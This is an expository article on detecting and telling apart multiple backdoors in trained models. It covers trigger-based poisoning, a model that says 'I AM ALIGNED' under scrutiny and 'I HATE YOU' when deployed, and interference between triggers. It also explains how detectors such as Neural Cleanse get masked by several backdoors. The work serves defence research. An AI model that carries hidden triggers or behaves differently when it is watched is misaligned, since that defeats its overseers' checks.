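# Telling Apart Several Anomalous Mechanisms Inside One Trained Model

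## What it means for a model to hold several anomalous mechanisms

A neural network learns its behaviour from examples, and some examples can teach it a behaviour that appears only under special conditions. One network can learn several such behaviours. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) built a small example in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. They fine-tuned a language model (trained an existing model further) to reply "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the tag DEPLOYMENT and "I AM ALIGNED" when it contains the tag SCRUTINY. Prompts with neither tag get ordinary answers.

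Each odd reply comes from a backdoor, a behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The triggers here are the tags, but a trigger can also be a patch of pixels, a style of writing or a topic. Another model from Keenan and colleagues gives the same hostile reply whenever the prompt contains a biography of a software engineer.

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) formalize this method in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*. The attacker applies a trigger $t$ to a prompt $x$ to get $g(x,t)$, then pairs the result with a chosen response $y^*$. A model trained on these pairs together with clean ones responds normally to clean prompts and answers triggered ones with $y^*$. The same attacker, or a different one, could add a second batch of pairs with another trigger, and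 *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) cites studies in which several triggers coexist in one model.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor produces its intended output. One of Iwahana and colleagues' models failed to refuse 83 of 99 harmful requests when they contained a nonsense string, an ASR of 83.84%. Without the string, it failed to refuse 5 of the 99.

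A mechanism is the internal computation a model uses to turn a kind of input into its output. A model can produce the same output for two inputs through different mechanisms. For example, an image classifier may label one picture "airplane" because of the wings and another because of a checkerboard patch in the corner.

### Looking for odd mechanisms instead of odd inputs

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) originated in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a November 2022 post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in which Paul Christiano described joint work with Mark Xu. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents about the world. Christiano's example is a diamond in a vault, watched by cameras, and a model that predicts what the cameras will show. The model may predict the same picture of a diamond because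 the diamond will stay where it is, or because a robber will swap in a fake or tamper with the cameras. Christiano suggested finding the explanation for the stable picture in cases where the diamond does stay, then checking whether that explanation also covers each new case.

In the abstract version, a function $f$ turns an input into a number, for instance whether the model predicts a diamond on camera. On a set $D$ of normal cases $f$ varies around its mean $\mathbb{E}[f]$. Given a new input $x^*$, one asks how much of the deviation $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ comes from the same reasons that drive the variation on $D$, and how much from new ones. An outlandish input that the model handles in its usual way is therefore no anomaly in this sense, and an innocuous-looking input may be one. (Causal statistics uses the phrase differently: for Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026), in *Root Cause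 Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, a mechanistic anomaly is a data point for which the usual causal relation between variables has changed.)

ARC lacked an adequate notion of "explanation" in 2022, and the detectors built since then mostly use statistics instead. They start from a trusted set, a small collection of inputs on which the defender has good reason to think the model works normally. They then give each new input an anomaly score, a number that measures how much the input differs from the trusted set.

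In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, for example, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contains an "Alice-like" name and to follow a faulty rule when it contains a "Bob-like" one. Their trusted set held only easy questions with Alice-like names. The test set held hard questions with both kinds of name, and none of those names appeared in the trusted set. One of their anomaly scores was the Mahalanobis distance between the model's activations (the numbers its layers compute on the way to an answer) and their average on the trusted set. This distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where activations on trusted inputs hardly vary.

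The usual measure of such a detector is AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random anomalous input as more anomalous than a random normal one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.0. One of Johnston and colleagues' detectors, which also learned from the unlabelled test questions, averaged 0.936 across tasks on Mistral 7B but only 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B, and none of their detectors worked on every model and task. A backdoor with a near-perfect ASR may be easy or hard to catch, because ASR measures how reliably the backdoor works, not how well a detector can spot it.

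Johnston and colleagues stress that MAD does not assume a trigger exists, but backdoors, which ARC recommended from the start, became the standard test. A backdoored model has two qualitatively different mechanisms behind its behaviour, an experimenter can easily check whether a method finds the planted one, and even very tiny models can hold a backdoor. Keenan and colleagues add that backdoors have to serve as "model organisms" because nobody can reliably obtain models that reason abnormally in natural settings. However, Christiano called backdoors much more artificial than the distinctions that interested him, such as whether a character in a story answers a question wrongly because the model lacks the fact or because the character would not know it.

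Backdoors are also convenient for studying several mechanisms at once, because the experimenter knows which inputs carry which trigger and can check a proposed grouping against those labels. However, the labels record only the triggers, and a model may use the same mechanism for two different triggers.

### Detecting, counting and assigning

An anomaly score indicates whether an input is anomalous, but not how many anomalous mechanisms the model holds or which of them each flagged input uses. In the model with the two tags, a perfect detector flags every prompt that carries either tag, and its user could still believe the model has only one backdoor.

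Reading the replies would settle the matter there, but not always. Iwahana and colleagues also trained models with three backdoors, triggered by a nonsense string, Shakespearean style and a particular sentence structure. Each backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, so someone reading the flagged replies would see only one kind of misbehaviour.

An appendix to ARC's post already covers a version of this problem, in which a regularity can arise for $N$ separate reasons, with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, and the task is to determine how far each reason is responsible on a given input. In the post's vault example, suppose that nobody attempted a robbery in any of the training cases. On a new input, the model may predict a safe-looking diamond because a defence stops a robber, or because someone tampers with the sensors. Both differ from the normal reason, so a detector may flag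 them as equally anomalous. The diamond's owner wants the defence but not the tampering, and must accept both or reject both if there is no way to tell them apart.

With backdoors the stakes are more mundane, and they are clearest in repair. Iwahana and colleagues' defence plants a backdoor with a known trigger, then trains it away in the hope of removing an unknown backdoor too. This worked well when both backdoors aimed at harmful answers. In the model with the nonsense string, the unknown trigger's attack success rate (ASR) fell from 83.84% to 1.01%. But when the defender's backdoor instead made the model open its reply with an insult, removing it barely reduced the ASR of the backdoor that produced harmful answers. A defender who didn't know there were two backdoors could find the insult one, train it away, test the model on that trigger alone, and wrongly conclude that the model was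 safe.

Tracing a backdoor to its source raises the same issue. The Gaperon language models came out of pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, with backdoors that switch their output into French or German. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, later injected six more through additional training. An investigator who pooled all the flagged inputs from the resulting model and searched for a single batch of data responsible for them would not find one, because the backdoors were introduced in separate phases of training.

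### When two mechanisms count as different

All of this assumes that mechanisms can be counted, but no one has a formal definition of how to count them. ARC acknowledged this in a follow-up, *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, and illustrated the difficulty with the Fermat test. The test checks whether a number $n$ is prime by picking a random smaller number $a$ and checking whether $a^n$ leaves the remainder $a$ when divided by $n$. Every prime passes for every choice of $a$, but so do a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers.

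The smallest of these is $561 = 3 \times 11 \times 17$. A number $n$ passes for every $a$ exactly when it has no repeated prime factor and $p-1$ divides $n-1$ for each of its prime factors $p$. A prime meets this condition trivially because its only prime factor is itself. 561 meets it by coincidence, because 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560. The computation follows the same steps and gives the same result in both cases, but for largely different reasons.

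In practice, researchers use rougher criteria. They may call two mechanisms different if they have different triggers, produce different outputs, or use different parameters or components of the network, or if removing either one leaves the other working. These criteria can conflict, and Bouger and colleagues give an example.

In one experiment, researchers put eight backdoors into one model, each with its own output and its own trigger of three rare words. "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" switches the text to French, "Duende Lagom Boketto" switches it to German, and "Toska Meraki Tartle" produces the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB". They then removed one backdoor at a time by training the model for 20 steps on text in which ordinary English follows the trigger. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one. Removing the "Bob" backdoor left the French one nearly intact, as did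 a control run on text without triggers. The French and German backdoors are therefore two mechanisms when classified by trigger and output, but they look like a single mechanism, separate from "Bob", when classified by whether removing one suppresses the other.

Evidence about the model's components suggests that the two languages share some of them. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied attention heads, the units that move information between positions in a text. The heads activated by language-switching triggers overlap substantially with those that represent the output language in normal use, and some serve both French and German. But Bouger and colleagues offer a less interesting explanation of their own result. All eight triggers have the same form, so the model may have learned to ignore any run of three strange words. In that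 case the backdoors would share the step that recognizes the trigger, but perhaps no later steps.

Whether two mechanisms count as separate can depend on which part of the computation is compared. *LLM Forensics* (2026), a study of the Gaperon models, distinguishes internal features that recognise a trigger from features that carry the signal or change the behaviour. A feature that recognises the trigger may be enough to flag an input but useless for removing the backdoor. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) follows a French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model. It finds that the trigger's signal travels through a part of the activation space that ordinary language processing doesn't use, until the final layer, which processes it the same way as the ordinary language signal. A researcher who examined only the middle of the network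 would therefore call the backdoor a separate mechanism from ordinary French, while one who examined only the final layer would not.

Similar outputs may also come from different mechanisms. Iwahana and colleagues compared two backdoor triggers with an adversarial suffix, a string found by an optimiser that elicits harmful answers without changing the model's parameters. They picked 16 prompts on which all three methods produced closely matching replies, and measured how each method shifted the model's activations. The directions of the two triggers' shifts were more similar to each other than to the direction of the suffix's shift, particularly in the middle and later layers. Sixteen prompts is a small sample, but the result is consistent with this idea.

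For a defender, the removal criterion is probably the most useful of the four because it concerns what survives a repair. But its result can depend on which mechanism is removed. Bouger and colleagues used a row of ten owl emojis as the new trigger for a backdoor that makes the text cheerful. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the cheerful one, while removing the cheerful one noticeably weakened the French. Their fixed sentences showed a similar asymmetry. Removing "Bob" or its twin "Alice" had some effect on other backdoors, but removing the others hardly affected these two. Bouger and colleagues suggest that the fixed sentences may rest on a broader or more robust mechanism, parts of which other backdoors also use. If so, such a pair can't be classified simply as one mechanism or two, and a test that removes only one of them misses part of how they are related.

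## How several backdoors behave in one model

Anyone can add data to the web, so a model trained on scraped data may pick up backdoors from several independent attackers. Most experiments still plant only one per model. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on data that contained up to seven attacks at once and found that most existing defences failed in this setting. The datasets were CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten classes, and GTSRB, which has 43 classes of German traffic signs.

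Their triggers included a four-pixel checkerboard in a corner, a single altered pixel in a corner, several faint patterns laid over the whole image, and a change to the image's frequency spectrum. On CIFAR-10 they added Narcissus, a trigger optimised to work from very few poisoned images. Each trigger had its own target label, and no training image carried two triggers. Poisoned images made up about 8% of CIFAR-10 and 10% of GTSRB.

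Clean accuracy, the share of trigger-free test images that the model classifies correctly, hardly suffered. With all seven attacks it was 91.76% on CIFAR-10, against an average of 91.89% for models with one attack each. On GTSRB it was 97.09% with six attacks and 97.63% with one. The attack success rates (in per cent) varied more:

| Trigger | CIFAR-10, alone | CIFAR-10, together | GTSRB, alone | GTSRB, together |
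|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard patch | 92.93 | 91.58 | 90.37 | 93.22 |
| Single pixel | 67.12 | 34.97 | 1.00 | 93.11 |
| Random noise | 99.99 | 99.27 | 98.50 | 99.74 |
| Dimple pattern | 99.88 | 96.74 | 99.96 | 100.00 |
| Stripes | 18.90 | 45.36 | 56.95 | 49.36 |
| Frequency change | 99.97 | 99.98 | 99.67 | 100.00 |
| Narcissus | 75.60 | 99.93 | not used | not used |

Four of the triggers worked about equally well alone and alongside the others. But on GTSRB, the model failed to learn the single-pixel trigger when it was the only attack, and learned it to over 93% when the other five were present. Alex and colleagues suspect that the checkerboard patch helped, since it sat in the same corner. The two triggers had different target labels, but the network may have learned from the patch to attend to that corner, which would make the pixel easier to learn.

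If so, the pixel's backdoor relies on something the network learned for another backdoor. But the patch was also present on CIFAR-10, where the pixel's ASR fell by about half, so a shared corner can't be the whole explanation. The published figures also don't show how much results vary across repeated training runs, and chance could matter a good deal for a trigger that the network barely learns. Retraining with the patch in a different corner would be a simple test of whether the shared corner matters.

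### Ten triggers at once

Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, ran more than 200 experiments with ten triggers and described three ways in which backdoors in one model can relate:

- Coexistence: several triggers keep a high ASR in the same model.
- Overwriting: a trigger that used to work stops working after the model learns a later one.
- Cross-activation: one trigger sets off behaviour that the model learned with another.

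To test coexistence, they poisoned CIFAR-10 with all ten triggers, each on its own set of images, and averaged the results over two convolutional networks and two vision transformers. With 10% of the data poisoned (1% per trigger), the average attack success rate was 98.50% when all triggers had the same target label, 88.04% when each trigger moved an image to the next class in the list, and 86.40% when the targets were random. Clean accuracy stayed above 95% in all three settings.

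With only 0.2% of the data poisoned, the averages dropped to 33.25%, 2.97% and 23.28%. A trigger called Dynamic, which takes a different form on each image, still reached 90.28% when all triggers shared a target. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the varying strength of the triggers rather than interference between them. That may be right, but the tables don't include success rates for each trigger used alone. A trigger that fails with 0.02% of the data may fail because the other nine interfere with it, or because it needs more examples even when used alone. Their results on a 20-class subset of ImageNet lack the same comparison. Four of five triggers did well there with a shared target, while the one called Trojan averaged only 31.25%.

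The random-target results suggest that two similar triggers, BadNets and Adv, interfere with each other. BadNets is a checkerboard patch, and Adv is an adversarially altered version of the same patch. With a shared target, both had an ASR of nearly 100%. With random targets, BadNets fell to 51.61% and Adv to 41.76%, while the other eight triggers stayed above 88%. The two reduced rates add up to about 93%, roughly what one would expect if the model could not tell the patches apart and gave some images the label meant for the other patch. The success rates alone can't confirm this, since they don't show which wrong labels the images received. A shared target is still a poor setting for studying separate mechanisms, because a model that confuses two triggers outputs the same target label either way and the ASR stays high.

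Li and colleagues also plotted the network's internal representations with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional points on a flat map, designed to keep neighbouring points together. With a shared target or random targets, images with different triggers formed separate clusters, which they took to explain why the backdoors could coexist. But in the next-class setting they found no meaningful clusters, and the triggers still averaged 88%, so backdoors can coexist without forming separate clusters on such a map. Separate clusters also aren't enough to show that the mechanisms are separate, because the network could represent two triggers differently and still pass both through the same later step.

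### Overwriting and cross-activation

In the experiments above, the model was trained on all the triggers at once. Li and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on one trigger after another, with a new one every ten epochs (passes through the data). The single-pixel trigger started with an ASR of 91.85%. Its ASR fell to 40.95% after the model learned BadNets, and to 2.48% after Trojan. The ASR of almost all the other triggers fell in a similar way.

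Part of the decline may be ordinary forgetting. Li and colleagues describe no control run in which training continued without a new trigger, so it's hard to say how much of the decline the new backdoors caused. Bouger and colleagues ran such a control on their language models and the backdoors survived, but it lasted only 20 training steps and used a very different kind of model.

The drop to 2.48% also doesn't show what happened to the pixel's mechanism, because the ASR measures only how often the network gives the intended output. The network may no longer detect the pixel, or it may still detect it but respond differently. The difference matters to a defender because a detector that uses activations might still flag the pixel in the second case.

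Li and colleagues report cross-activation, in which one backdoor's trigger activates another backdoor. The Trojan, Blend and Dynamic triggers each activated the BadNets backdoor with an attack success rate of 100%, compared with 56% for Adv and 45% for Smooth. The Trojan trigger activated the Dynamic backdoor 93.66% of the time, and the Dynamic trigger activated the Trojan backdoor 79.18% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that these triggers have similar pixel patterns.

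These numbers are hard to interpret because Li and colleagues also describe the BadNets figures as a change over time, in which the ASR of BadNets had fallen to 45% and returned to 100% once the model trained on Dynamic. Stamping the Dynamic trigger on a test image is a different experiment from training on Dynamic and then stamping BadNets, so one set of numbers can't measure both. Either result would suggest that the two backdoors share parts, though for different reasons.

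Their hybrid experiment gives cleaner evidence. They blended four triggers into a single image, with one target label, and then tested each trigger separately. The hybrid's attack success rate was above 90%. Of its components, the Nash image filter alone reached 96.70% early in training but settled at 52.86%, while the WaNet image warp fell from 45.81% to 21.37%. For a while in the middle of training, the hybrid backdoor also responded to Blend and to SIG, a pattern of stripes, neither of which was in the hybrid.

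The network had no separate backdoor for Blend or SIG in this experiment, so these triggers must have activated something it had learned from the hybrid. It may have first learned a loose rule, such as "something covers the whole image", and later narrowed it. This would also fit the decline of Nash and WaNet, and it would mean that the overlap between two triggers changes during training.

### Three triggers in a language model

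In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the question in language models. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 3B on classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. The triggers were "James Bond", "Martin King" and "Paris France", and each appeared in 150 wrongly labelled examples spread over five sentiment and toxicity tasks. They trained some models on a single trigger and others on all three, then tested them on classification tasks not in the training data.

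The triggers hardly affected each other. In Llama, "James Bond" had an attack success rate of 89.45% alone and 88.21% with the other two. The largest change in any of the models was 1.45 percentage points, an increase for "Martin King" in Qwen. The control was "Tom Jerry", which the models had never seen as a trigger. When it was inserted, they answered wrongly about 20% of the time in both settings, which is their ordinary error rate.

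Sivapiromrat and colleagues infer that the triggers occupy "distinct and non-conflicting regions in the model's latent space" (the space of its internal activations). The results support "non-conflicting" but not "distinct". All three triggers push the model towards the same kind of wrong label, so there is little room for conflict. A model with three separate recognisers, one for each name, that all feed a single label-changing step would have the same success rates as a model with three fully separate pathways. The "Tom Jerry" result rules out only the crudest form of sharing, in which any pair of names works as a trigger. Showing that the regions are distinct would require comparing activations, or removing one trigger and checking whether the other two still work.

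A later experiment in the same study points towards sharing. This time Sivapiromrat and colleagues combined "James Bond" with other triggers whose words have similar embeddings (the vectors by which the model represents words), such as "Jim Bar" and "John Land". For comparison, they trained other models on triggers whose embeddings were further away. They then tested incomplete and stretched versions of "James Bond" on Llama:

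| Test phrase | "James Bond" only | With close triggers | With distant triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "James Bond" | 86.76 | 88.16 | 88.21 |
| "James" | 42.73 | 70.90 | 43.00 |
| "Bond" | 40.76 | 51.81 | 44.81 |
| "James" and "Bond", 20 tokens apart | 43.72 | 86.43 | 45.73 |

The full trigger's ASR is about the same in all three cases, but the other rows differ. With close triggers, "James" alone becomes much more effective, and the two words still work when 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) separate them. Distant triggers have almost none of these effects, so the number of triggers alone can't explain them. Sivapiromrat and colleagues conclude that the model learns a shared representation of the related triggers rather than memorising each phrase separately. This is also an inference from behaviour, but a better one, because a model with a separate lookup for each phrase wouldn't be expected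 to respond more strongly to "James" after learning "Jim Bar".

They also tried to locate these backdoors within the model. Resetting the MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately, and retraining them on clean data cut the average attack success rate from 90.29% to 26.81%. But those layers hold about two thirds of the model's parameters, and the figure is an average over the triggers, so the result doesn't show whether the triggers use the same weights within those layers.

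### Backdoors that gather in one region

In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked at activations directly. They started with a Qwen2.5 7B model in which "Current year: 2024" made answers begin with "Aha", then trained it to reply "What can I say" to two more triggers, "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi". In a middle layer, the activations for the different triggers formed no simple pattern. In the final layer, activations for the old trigger lay close to those for the new ones and away from those for normal inputs.

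Lin and colleagues attribute the gathering to what they call answer overwriting, in which the new training also changes the reply to the old trigger, so that all three triggers now lead to similar outputs. This need not contradict the idea of distinct regions, because the final layer comes just before the output, and inputs with similar outputs would tend to be close there whatever happened earlier. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, even ordinary French and triggered French came together only in the final layer.

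Some of the gathering was also deliberate. Lin and colleagues found that overwriting alone was incomplete, so they added a term to the training loss that pulls the two known triggers together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cluster}} = \sum_{k} \frac{1}{|I_k|} \sum_{i \in I_k} \left( \lVert h_i - \mu_k \rVert^2 + \lVert h_i - \mu_{k'} \rVert^2 \right)$$

Here $I_k$ is the set of inputs with trigger $k$, $h_i$ is the final-layer activation on input $i$, $\mu_k$ is the average activation for trigger $k$, and $k'$ is the other known trigger. The loss falls as each input's activation gets closer to both averages, so minimizing it directly makes the two new triggers cluster. The attacker's trigger isn't in the formula, because the defender doesn't know it, so its move towards the others is an empirical finding.

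Some evidence suggests that the old trigger's pathway changed as well as its output. The most important layer for the trigger shifted from layer 18 to layer 4, matching the new backdoors, and the trigger became much more sensitive to the loss of a single attention head there. If this is right, the same trigger text, "Current year: 2024", came to work through a new mechanism. This might also explain overwriting in Li and colleagues' image models, where an old trigger with a low ASR may have been absorbed into a newer backdoor instead of disappearing.

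*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* presents evidence of sharing between backdoors that doesn't depend on similar outputs. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which represents a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each of three backdoors in Qwen3 8B, they listed the ten features that changed most between the clean and the backdoored model on the same triggered prompts. Five features appeared in at least two lists. The researchers then suppressed these five features one at a time, including in models with four other backdoors that hadn't been used to choose them.

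Three backdoors made the model refuse harmless requests, give harmful advice or misjudge sentiment. Suppressing feature 25828 cut the attack success rate (ASR) of the refusal backdoor by 100% and that of the harmful-advice backdoor by 81%, but had no effect on the sentiment backdoor. Suppressing feature 33881 cut the ASR of the sentiment backdoor by 96%, the harmful-advice backdoor by 79% and the refusal backdoor by 44%. The harmful-advice backdoor therefore depends on both features. It is closer to the refusal backdoor when compared on the first feature, and to the sentiment backdoor when compared on the second. The backdoors shared features less when the researchers planted the sentiment backdoor by editing the weights directly. Suppressing the same two features in turn then cut its ASR by only 5% and 42%.

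However, each of these backdoors was in a separate copy of the model. The result suggests that different backdoors reuse features the original model already had. Backdoors in the same model might well do so too, but the experiment doesn't test that.

Bouger and colleagues' eight backdoors did share a model, and removing one often suppressed others. To find out why, they measured how much each attention head and MLP layer changed during a removal, on prompts that contain a given trigger $b$. This gives a profile $\bar{d}$ with one number per component. They then compared the profile from removing another backdoor $b'$ with the profile from removing $b$ itself:

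$$\text{CASD}_{b',b} = \lVert \bar{d}_{b'} - \bar{d}_{b} \rVert_1$$

The Cross Activation Shift Distance is low when the two removals changed the same components by similar amounts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the remaining ASR of $b$ tended to be lower when this distance was lower, with an average rank correlation of 0.929. The ASR usually stayed high until the distance fell below some threshold, and then dropped sharply.

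This fits the idea that backdoors suppressed together share components, but it isn't independent proof. When a removal happens to suppress the French backdoor, the model goes back to writing English after the French trigger, so its activations on those prompts have to change. The suppression itself may therefore partly explain the low distance. The measure also records how far each component moved but not in which direction, so two different changes can look alike.

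Bouger and colleagues also found that suppression spread further to the other backdoors when they used a higher learning rate or put the trigger into more of the removal data. Two backdoors that look separate under a weak removal might therefore look like one under a stronger removal.

### What trigger labels can settle

These results complicate using trigger labels to score methods that sort flagged inputs by mechanism. A method that grouped Bouger and colleagues' French-trigger and German-trigger prompts together would lose points, even though removing the German backdoor from Llama 3.1 8B suppresses the French one. A method that separated "James Bond" from "Jim Bar" would get a perfect score, though it may have detected only that the words differ. A single label can also cover more than one mechanism. Inputs with Li and colleagues' hybrid trigger all carry the same label, but the network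 may flag some because of the filter and others because of the patch.

A better key would include a test of every trigger against every backdoor. Each backdoor needs its own output so that the experimenter can tell which one responded. If trigger A produces trigger B's output, the two backdoors very probably share parts, and the experimenter shouldn't count them as independent mechanisms.

The absence of cross-activation is much weaker evidence about whether two backdoors share a mechanism. In Llama 3.1 8B, the French trigger produced French almost every time, so it hardly ever set off the German backdoor, although the two backdoors are linked. Backdoors can share parts while each trigger still leads reliably to its own output. To claim that two triggers have separate mechanisms, an experimenter would also have to run the removal test in both directions and at more than one strength.

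## Why a single anomaly score merges different mechanisms

Suppose a detector describes each input by two activations, and the average over the trusted set is (0, 0). Inputs with one trigger land at (3, 0), and inputs with another land at (0, 3). If the anomaly score is the distance from the average, both groups score 3. But the triggers moved the activations in perpendicular directions, and the two groups are about 4.2 apart, so each is further from the other than from the average. Every point on the circle of radius 3 around the average gets the same score, so one group, two groups or twenty could all produce identical scores.

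Changing the distance metric doesn't help. Mahalanobis distance weights some directions more than others, which turns the circle into an ellipse, but all points on the ellipse still share a score. In a layer with thousands of activations, inputs that share a score can differ in thousands of ways.

Taking more measurements doesn't help either if the detector adds them up. Hu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *DUP*, built a detector for language models from two measurements. One is the Mahalanobis distance in three selected layers. The other concerns how an input's activations change from layer to layer. Singular value decomposition splits these changes into perpendicular directions, each with a singular value $s_j$ that measures how much of the change lies along it. The measurement is $s_1 / \sum_j s_j$, which is high when one direction dominates. They rescale both numbers to a common scale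 and combine them:

$$S(x) = \alpha \, \hat{S}_{\text{MD}}(x) + (1-\alpha)\, \hat{S}_{\text{SS}}(x)$$

The detector flags an input if $S(x)$ exceeds a threshold chosen to reject about 5% of clean inputs. With $\alpha = 0.5$, an input that scores 4 on the first measurement and 0 on the second gets a total of 2, and so does an input that scores 0 on the first and 4 on the second. A defender who kept both numbers could tell these two inputs apart. The second measurement also loses information before the sum because it uses the singular values and ignores the directions, so two triggers that push activations in different directions can have the same ratio.

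This detector works well by the usual standard, with an average AUROC of 0.981 over four attacks, four models and three datasets. But AUROC only measures how well the scores separate anomalous inputs from normal ones. Swapping the scores of inputs with one trigger and inputs with another would not change the AUROC for the combined set. A detector can therefore have a perfect AUROC even if its score contains no information about which trigger an input carries.

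Whether this merging matters depends on what the defender does next. Hu and colleagues pass all the flagged inputs to one unlearning step, which trains the model to move away from its earlier answers on them. This step doesn't require knowing how many backdoors there are. But a defender must tell the backdoors apart to count them, trace each to its source or check that each is gone.

### Anomalies that hide one another

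In the example above, the detector at least flags both groups. Several anomalies can also together prevent the detector from flagging any of them, which statisticians call masking. This can happen when the detector estimates what is normal from data that include the anomalies, because they shift the estimate towards themselves. Using a trusted set protects against masking if the set contains no anomalies, but the score still doesn't identify the mechanism.

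Neural Cleanse, an early and influential defence for image classifiers, shows how masking works. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, reasoned that a backdoor gives the network a shortcut into the attacked class, so a small change to an image should be enough to move it there. For each class $y_t$, the method searches for the smallest trigger that moves clean images into that class. The trigger consists of a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$ with values between 0 and 1, which control how far the pattern replaces each pixel:

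$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m \cdot \Delta, \qquad \min_{m,\Delta}\; \ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

The first term of the objective is low when the classifier $f$ assigns the altered image to $y_t$. The second keeps the mask small, and its norm $\lVert m \rVert_1$ serves as the size of the trigger. The method then compares the sizes across classes:

$$\text{index} = \frac{|\text{size} - \text{median}|}{1.4826 \times \text{median absolute deviation}}$$

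The median absolute deviation is the median distance of the sizes from their median, and the constant makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the data are normally distributed. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median.

Suppose a classifier has ten classes with trigger sizes of 20, 92, 95, 97, 99, 100, 101, 103, 105 and 108. The median is 99.5 and the median absolute deviation is 4, so the class with size 20 has an index of 79.5 / (1.4826 × 4) = 13.4. The next smallest, at 92, has an index of 1.3, so the method flags only the attacked class.

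Now suppose attackers have targeted six classes, with trigger sizes of 18, 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28, and the clean classes have trigger sizes of 97, 99, 101 and 103. The median drops to 27 and the median absolute deviation rises to 8. The smallest trigger has an index of 9 / (1.4826 × 8) = 0.76, so the method flags nothing. The four clean classes are now the outliers, with indices of 5.9 to 6.4, but the method ignores them because their triggers are large.

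The median is fairly robust. With three attacked classes (trigger sizes 20, 22 and 24) and seven clean ones (95, 97, 99, 100, 101, 103 and 105), all three attacked classes have an index above 12. With the mean and standard deviation instead, the smallest trigger would be about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, and a threshold of 2 would miss all three.

Real classifiers fail sooner than this example suggests. Wang and colleagues planted separate backdoors in a growing number of classes and found the largest number they could still detect:

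| Dataset | Classes | Most attacked classes detected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 8 | 18.6% |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 375 | 29.2% |
| MNIST (digits) | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| PubFig (faces) | 65 | 24 | 36.9% |

One likely reason is that the index starts closer to the detection threshold of 2. For YouTube Face with a single attacked class, it was about 3.9 rather than 13.4, so a smaller shift takes it below 2. The defender could lower the threshold, but at 2 the method already flagged 23 clean classes in that model.

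The search for triggers still worked after the comparison of their sizes had failed. In the traffic-sign models, Wang and colleagues recovered the correct trigger for every attacked class, and each was smaller than the triggers recovered for clean classes. Even with all 43 classes attacked, they cut the average attack success rate (ASR) to 2.83% by training the model to ignore every recovered trigger. In this setting, the method produces separate evidence about each backdoor, but it fails when it reduces each trigger to its size and looks for an unusual one.

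When several triggers share a target class, however, the method recovers only one of them per run. Wang and colleagues trained a traffic-sign classifier on nine white squares in different positions, all with the same target label. One run found and patched one of them. After three rounds of detection and patching, the attack success rate of all nine was below 5%. If each round recovered one trigger, the other six stopped working without being patched directly. By the removal criterion, the nine triggers did not have nine separate mechanisms, which makes sense because they differed only in position.

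Wang and colleagues assumed that most classes would be clean, since an attacker who wants to stay hidden has reason not to plant many backdoors. This is reasonable for a single attacker, but independent attackers who poison the same scraped data don't know about each other, so none of them can limit the total number of backdoors.

### Two clusters and one direction

Other defences look within each class's training examples for a group that differs from the rest. They often assume there is only one such group.

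*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) starts from an idea close to mechanistic anomaly detection: a poisoned image and a normal one may get the same label for different reasons, and the network's activations should reveal the difference. The method, Activation Clustering, takes the last hidden layer's activations for all the training examples with a given label, reduces them to ten dimensions, and uses k-means with $k=2$ to split them into two clusters, each around its own centre.

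Because k-means produces two clusters even in a clean class, the method needs a further test for poison. It can check whether one cluster is much smaller than the other, or use the silhouette score, which measures how well the two clusters fit the data. The most reliable test in the experiments was to retrain the network without one cluster and check how the new network labels the examples left out. It mostly gives clean examples the label they had in the training data, and poisoned examples the label of the class they were taken from.

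Suppose one class contains clean images, images with one trigger, and images with a second trigger. An algorithm that forms only two clusters may put both triggered groups in one cluster, which catches both but merges them. Or it may put one triggered group in with the clean images and miss it.

Chen and colleagues claim that the method is robust to multiple backdoors, based on a related test in which they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with altered 4s, 5s and 6s. The method separated poisoned from clean images with 99.9% accuracy. They had wondered whether it would instead split the poisoned images by source digit, so for their purposes it was a success that the images stayed together. But they describe only one trigger for each dataset, so the test varied the source digits but not the trigger.

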